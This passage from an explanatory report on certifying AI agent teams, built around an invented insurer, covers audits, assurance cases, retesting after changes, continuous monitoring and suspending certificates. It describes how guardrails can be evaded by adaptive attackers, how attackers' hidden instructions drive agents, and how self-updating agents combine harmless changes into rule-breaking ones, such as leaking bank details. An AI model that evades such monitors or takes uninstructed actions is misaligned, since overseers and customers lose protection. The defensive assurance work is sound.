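| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

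In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become possible during the year and thought levels 3 and 4 needed more research.

Deeper access doesn't make the evidence more trustworthy. If an auditor can read all the logs but the operator could have rewritten them, the evidence grade is still 1. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to detect omissions, such as sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones and giving employees a protected way to report problems.

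Companies sometimes refuse access to protect trade secrets or customers' data. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier has to ask about this before the audit. If it can't do an adequate audit without the information, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or in a secure computing environment, where the company can't watch the tests. If the company still refuses without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. A standard could apply the ISO rule before the audit and have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from such refusals during it.

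Brundage and colleagues designed these levels for companies that train their own models. The hypothetical insurer buys its model from a supplier, so a single level would not describe its audit well. The insurer can give the auditor its code, prompts, logs and a full copy of the claims team, but only the supplier can give access to the model's internals. The auditor could therefore examine every handoff in detail but test the model only from outside. The audit report should list the auditor's access to each component.

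## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing a certificate

After the tests and the audit, the assessor must decide from a mixture of strong and weak evidence whether the system meets the standard. Any certificate needs an expiry date, because the model, the claims and the attackers can all change soon after the last test.

### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and to the known reasons for doubt. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. In the papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, work on regulation relies mainly on assurance cases and analysis of the rules. Assurance cases suit agents because the assessor has to write down what could be wrong with each piece of evidence, which a list of passed tests leaves out.

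The main claim about the invented claims team could be that it keeps payment errors and data leaks within its required limits while it works inside its operating envelope. The assessor breaks this into smaller claims that evidence can support or contradict. The results in the table are invented. They come from the earlier tests and audit, and from a new test of lost messages run after the insurer fixed the double payments.

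| Claim | Evidence | Reasons for doubt | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim goes above $2,000 without a handler's approval | The assessor read the payment service's code and matched every large payment over 180 days to an approval | Handlers caught only 74% of planted errors | If 1% of payments in the queue are wrong, handlers approve one about every ten working days |
| The team stops at least 99% of wrong figures before money leaves | One wrong payment in 473 runs | The agents caught few errors themselves, so the result depends on one check in the payment service | Up to one wrong payment every 50 days |
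| The team handles at least 95% of lost messages correctly and never pays twice | Three late claims and no double payments in 190 new runs | The tester tried few pairs of faults | Up to about 4% of lost messages delay a claim |
| No email contains another customer's data | The scanner checked 71,400 of 72,000 emails | It stopped for a day and a half, and may not recognise every kind of data | Leaks among the 600 unchecked emails, or in data the scanner doesn't recognise |

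An assessor may doubt the claim, the evidence, or whether the evidence supports the claim. If a customer reports a leaked email, the claim is false and the certificate can't be issued until the problem is fixed. If the insurer could have edited the log, the assessor needs another record of the same events. If all the test invoices were neatly typed, the results may be accurate but provide little evidence about handwritten invoices, so the assessor needs new tests.

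In this invented case, the assessor should withhold the certificate until the insurer has scanned the 600 stored emails, which is quick and cheap. The insurer must decide whether to accept the other risks, because the assessor decides only whether the system meets the standard. AIUC argues that the institution should judge whether a deployment falls within its own risk appetite.

### Which level of assurance the evidence supports

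The hypothetical insurer's evidence supports a positive opinion (reasonable assurance) for some claims, but only a statement that no problems were found (limited assurance) for others.

The evidence on the $2,000 limit probably supports reasonable assurance, because the assessor read the code, checked the change records and examined every large payment. The fault tests could also support reasonable assurance, but only for the named faults and the tested mix of claims. For data leaks and attacks, limited assurance is more realistic. Three testers tried attacks for five days and failed, so the assessor can fairly say that "nothing came to our attention that suggests an outsider can redirect a payment", but not that outsiders cannot redirect payments.

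A result with 95% statistical confidence doesn't automatically give reasonable assurance. The 95% accounts only for chance in which runs the tester sampled, not for unrealistic test claims, a judge that misclassifies failures or a log with missing entries. Even a result with 99% confidence could support only limited assurance if its records came from a log that the insurer could edit.

A single opinion on the whole team would have to use the lower level. Separate opinions on each claim are more useful, as long as the report keeps them clearly apart.

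### From the sandbox to live claims

Most of this evidence comes from a copy of the system, and the live one may behave differently. A staged release lets the insurer find differences while few customers are exposed to them. The invented team could go live in three stages:

1. For a month, the team proposes a decision on each claim, and handlers settle the claim without seeing the proposal.
2. The team settles 40 claims a day, and a handler checks each payment before it goes out.
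3. The team settles up to 400 claims a day, and handlers settle 20 random ones again from scratch.

The insurer should decide in advance what conditions must be met to move to the next stage. The trial without customers can't show how people respond to the agents' emails, so the second stage will probably reveal new problems even if the first goes perfectly.

Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations might assess an agent more as they would an apprentice, by building up evidence over time. They add that the comparison fails on accountability, because nobody can sanction an AI system. A named manager should therefore approve each stage.

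The assessor then compares live results with test results, after allowing for differences between the two sets of claims. Suppose that in tests the team got 1% of typed invoices and 8% of handwritten ones wrong. Handwritten invoices made up 5% of the test claims but make up 15% of the live ones.

error rate in tests = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%

expected live error rate = 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 8% = 2.05%

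After allowing for the change in invoices, the assessor should expect about 2% of live claims to go wrong even if the team works exactly as it did in the tests. That is about 12 errors in 600 claims. If handlers recheck 600 live claims by settling them again and find 24 errors, chance is an unlikely explanation for the excess, and the assessor should look for something the sandbox lacked, such as long email exchanges with upset customers.

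### What the certificate should state

AIUC lists what an assurance record could identify, including the configuration, the operating envelope, the version of the criteria and any open findings. It also suggests six possible statuses: approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired and due for reassessment. With an expiry date and the levels of assurance added, a certificate for the invented team might contain these entries:

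| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Four named agents on one dated model version; prompt hashes in a confidential annex |
| Operating envelope | Home-insurance claims for water damage, up to 400 a day; automatic payments up to $2,000 per claim and $100,000 a day |
| Criteria | Version 1.2 of an invented standard |
| Tests | Faults and attacks in January and February 2027; live claims in March and April 2027 |
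| Conclusions | Reasonable assurance on the payment limit and named faults; limited assurance on data leaks and attacks |
| Auditor's independence | Grade 2 for control, shared components and evidence |
| Open findings | One, on handlers' approvals; fix due by 30 June 2027 |
| Monitoring | Hourly checks of prompts and approvals; 20 claims settled again each day; new attack and fault tests every quarter |
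| Accountable owner | The insurer's head of claims |
| Status | Conditionally approved |
| Expiry | 28 February 2028, or earlier after a material change |

A certificate expires one year after the fault and attack tests end. If the year began when the certifier signed it, a slow certifier would make old evidence look newer.

The open finding is that handlers often miss invoices that the insurer has already paid under another claim. The public version shouldn't describe this in detail, because a dishonest repairer could exploit it. The certificate should also link to a page with its current status, so that a customer who saved a copy in May can find out about a suspension in July.

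### Which changes need new tests

AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. It lists ten groups of changes, and the table applies them to the invented team.

| What changes | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider or safety settings | The supplier retires the dated model version | Everything |
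| Prompts, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | The correspondence agent gets a shorter prompt | Its emails and all its handoffs |
| Data sources or the mix of live data | More customers send handwritten invoices | Error rates by type of invoice |
| Tools, connected systems or outside communications | The insurer changes its email service | Lost and repeated emails, and the scanner |
| Permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | The automatic limit rises to $3,000 | Approvals and attacks on payments |
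| Memory, autonomy, delegation or interaction between agents | Agents start to remember past claims | Everything, because one claim's errors could now affect others |
| Monitoring, logs, recovery or human oversight | Fewer handlers work on approvals | The planted-error test |
| Hosting, supply chain or critical outside companies | The system moves to another cloud provider | Tool faults, access and logs |
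| Scale, location, customers or intended use | The team starts to handle storm damage | The scope, with new test claims |
| Threats, incidents, performance or newly found capabilities | A new attack works on a similar system | That attack and variations on it |

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the organisation can show which parts of the system the change doesn't affect. This is easier when the change is to ordinary code than when it is to a model. The insurer can show that a new layout for the approval screen doesn't affect the policy lookup, but all four agents share one model, so a new model version could affect any of them.

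The phrase "could reasonably alter" is open to judgement, and an insurer that pays for retests has a reason to call a change minor. A standard should therefore name some changes that always count as material, such as a new model version or a higher payment limit. It could also let the insurer agree on a plan for expected changes. Mirto and colleagues cite final US guidance on such plans for AI-enabled medical devices. Under that guidance, a manufacturer describes future changes, and how it will test them, before making them.

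### Updates that are unsafe only together

Targeted tests can miss a problem that arises only when two changes are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to the group that may use stored bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account.

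One experiment ran each request with neither of two updates, with each one separately, and with both. It counted a failure only if the agent behaved safely in the first three runs and broke a safety rule in the fourth. Another experiment looked for sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present.

| Benchmark | Cases where a pair failed | Cases where only the full triple failed | Pair failures left after whole-system retests |
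|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) | 6 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few cases to analyse | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) | 5 |

Even retesting the whole system after updates left 12 of the 43 pair failures, because test runs reveal only the interactions they trigger. A monitor that checked risky combinations just before the agent acted left three and added about 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left one but added 80 to 140 seconds.

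These rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. Zhang and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-32B, and studied the components of a single agent. The AgentDojo cases were all variations of one refund calculation and drew on only 11 updates, so the 22 failures are closely related. The experiment does show that Spera's point about safe agents also applies to safe updates, and that testing every pair isn't always enough.

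Suppose the invented insurer adds customers' bank details to the claim file in March so that the assessment agent can check who gets paid. In May, it tells the correspondence agent to answer repairers' questions with all the details in the file. Each update passes its own tests, but with both in place, the correspondence agent sends a customer's bank details to a repairer. The email scanner wouldn't flag this, because it checks only for other customers' data.

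The insurer should therefore test the exact combination that will go live, even if separate groups of engineers prepared the updates. Undoing an update can also create an untested system. If the insurer adds updates A, B and C in turn and tests after each one, it has tested A, A+B and A+B+C. If it then removes B, it will be running A+C, which it has not tested.

### Audits, retests and continuous monitoring

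The interval between assessments determines how long a new fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a change makes the invented team get 1% of claims wrong, or four a day, and the next assessment is certain to catch the fault. If the change is equally likely on any day, an annual audit would find the fault after six months on average, or about 730 wrong claims. A quarterly test would find it after about 180 wrong claims.

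AIUC-1 combines an annual audit with quarterly attack tests. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certificate reflects only the audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results. The audit and the tests also cover different things, since an attack test won't show whether handlers read what they approve.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose replacing occasional audits with continuous checks. They argue that there are too few auditors to review agents that change quickly and may exist only briefly. They follow the example of cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of their controls. TAIP breaks each rule into claims, connects each claim to a control and its records, and turns the records into a pass or a fail. It then combines these results into a status for the system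 and the organisation.

For example, a program at the hypothetical insurer could check every hour that each large payment has an approval. If one were missing, the claim about the payment limit would fail, and the certification status of the whole claims team would change within the hour.

The evidence for TAIP is still thin. It reached level 4, "posture-ready", on a benchmark that Lupo and colleagues designed themselves. They also applied it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, using Australia's AI guardrails. The Copilot application shows how to connect rules to records, but not that TAIP catches more failures than an audit.

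Continuous checks find only the failures that someone has written a check for. If the insurer replays the same 50 old claims every day and none has a two-page invoice, the replays will never reveal that the agents ignore second pages. The 20 random claims that handlers settle again each day are a better safeguard. If 1% of claims are wrong, each day's sample has an 18% chance of including one, so handlers should come across the fault in five or six days on average.

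A sensible standard would combine continuous checks of hard limits, quarterly fault and attack tests, and a full reassessment each year. There is little evidence on the best intervals, since only 14 of the 262 papers in the review by Mirto and colleagues deal mainly with validity over time. Yearly reassessment would be more frequent than the usual three-year cycle for ISO management certificates, though certifiers such as Amtivo require further audits during that cycle.

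Renewal tests should again use new claims and new attacks. The assessor can add last year's test runs to this year's only if the configuration and the mix of claims are the same.

### What the NIST proof establishes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's 1931 theorem on the limits of mathematical proof to the guardrails that block forbidden prompts. A journal published the paper in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev works, announced it in June as support for abandoning "one and done" security.

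The proof is about a checker, a fixed program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. So for some forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that outputs them is longer than n bits.
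2. Suppose the checker could verify this truth for one of those prompts. A search program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
3. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n. If the code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits. A program far shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the truth for any of those prompts.

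A second version of the theorem covers prompts of limited length. Together, the two versions show that any fixed checker cannot verify some truths about forbidden prompts. The unverifiable truth in the proof concerns the length of programs, not whether a guardrail stops the prompt, and the policy blocks these prompts by definition.

Vassilev's proof lacks a step needed for its conclusion, which NIST repeats, that for any policy there is some prompt that will evade it. No prompt can get past a fixed guardrail that rejects every prompt, although the system behind it would be useless. The conclusion may well be right for useful systems, but the better evidence for it comes from experiments in which attackers who adapted to published defences beat most of them.

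The proof therefore establishes very little about one-time security checks. It doesn't give a success rate, cost or method for an attack, or show when a test goes out of date. It applies equally to updated guardrails, because each new set is fixed until the next update. It also doesn't provide a way around the invented insurer's $2,000 limit, which depends on comparing two numbers, not on interpreting language.

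Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Existing certifiers' rules for suspending and withdrawing certificates are slow. Under its *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, TUV USA suspends a client for up to six months if the client refuses an audit. PJR, another certifier, withdraws a certificate if it still hasn't received an acceptable plan or fix about 135 days after the audit. The invented team could handle 54,000 claims in those 135 days.

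The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are a better starting point. They are mainly for developers and evaluators, but may also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents. A certifier could attach its own duties to each of the practices' five stages.

| Stage | What the practices recommend | What the certifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Define how to score severity, run drills and let outsiders report problems | Agree in advance which scores lead to suspension |
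| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity and check the monitors themselves | Require prompt notice of incidents |
| Respond | Keep evidence and shut down the unwanted activity | Suspend the certificate |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Review the fix and the new tests |
| Report | Inform affected parties, the government and the public | Update the public status and give the reason |

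The practices define a "control incident" too narrowly for a certificate. The definition covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, and it counts actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. But a leak of bank details harms the customer whether or not anyone instructed it. AIUC's proposed definition of an incident is a better trigger because it covers data leaks, losses and failed controls, whatever the cause.

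A near miss alone should not lead to suspension. If the email scanner stops a leak, the control has worked. But if the scanner goes from stopping one leak a month to stopping ten in a week, the insurer should find out what changed and retest the team.

Suppose a customer of the hypothetical insurer receives an email with someone else's bank details. The insurer stops the correspondence agent and tells the certifier the same day, and the certifier suspends the certificate. Once the insurer has fixed the cause and the team of agents has passed a retest, the certifier changes the status to "restricted" for a month, during which a handler reads every email before it goes out. If there are no further leaks, the certifier restores the full certificate.

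The certifier should withdraw the certificate if the insurer can't find the cause of the incident by a fixed deadline or has changed the system so much that the certificate no longer describes it. It should also withdraw the certificate if the insurer hid the incident, because otherwise an insurer that expects a suspension for reporting an incident would have a good reason to hide it.

Suspending a certificate doesn't switch off the agents. Customers are protected only if the insurer shuts the agents down, whether by choice or because a regulator or contract requires it.

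### False confidence and narrow certificates

Critics can reasonably object that a certificate for a fast-changing system does more harm than good. The insurer might replace a prompt the day after the certifier signs, but the insurer's website would still display the badge for a year. For this reason, Lupo and colleagues argue that trustworthiness should be a continuous signal rather than a static certificate.

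AIUC, which sells certification, warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If 30 insurers pass the same test suite, a blind spot in that suite affects all of them, even though their certificates look like separate pieces of evidence.

Defenders of certification can reply that a dated, narrow certificate covers only the version tested. It names one configuration, one kind of claim and one period of testing, so a buyer can check whether it still applies. Without a certificate, the buyer would probably have to rely on the supplier's own assurances, which go out of date just as quickly and usually contain less detail.

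This reply is convincing for a company that compares the certificate with the system it is buying, but much less so for a policyholder who sees only a logo. A standard should therefore forbid suppliers from showing the logo without the certificate's scope and test date and a link to its current status.

Narrow certificates can also discourage useful changes. An insurer might delay an urgent security fix to avoid a retest. The standard should let it install the fix immediately, with the certificate marked "due for reassessment" until the tests are complete.

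To address shared blind spots, certifiers would have to vary their tests and sometimes let a competitor retest a system they had passed. Putting a date and a narrow scope on a certificate doesn't solve this problem.
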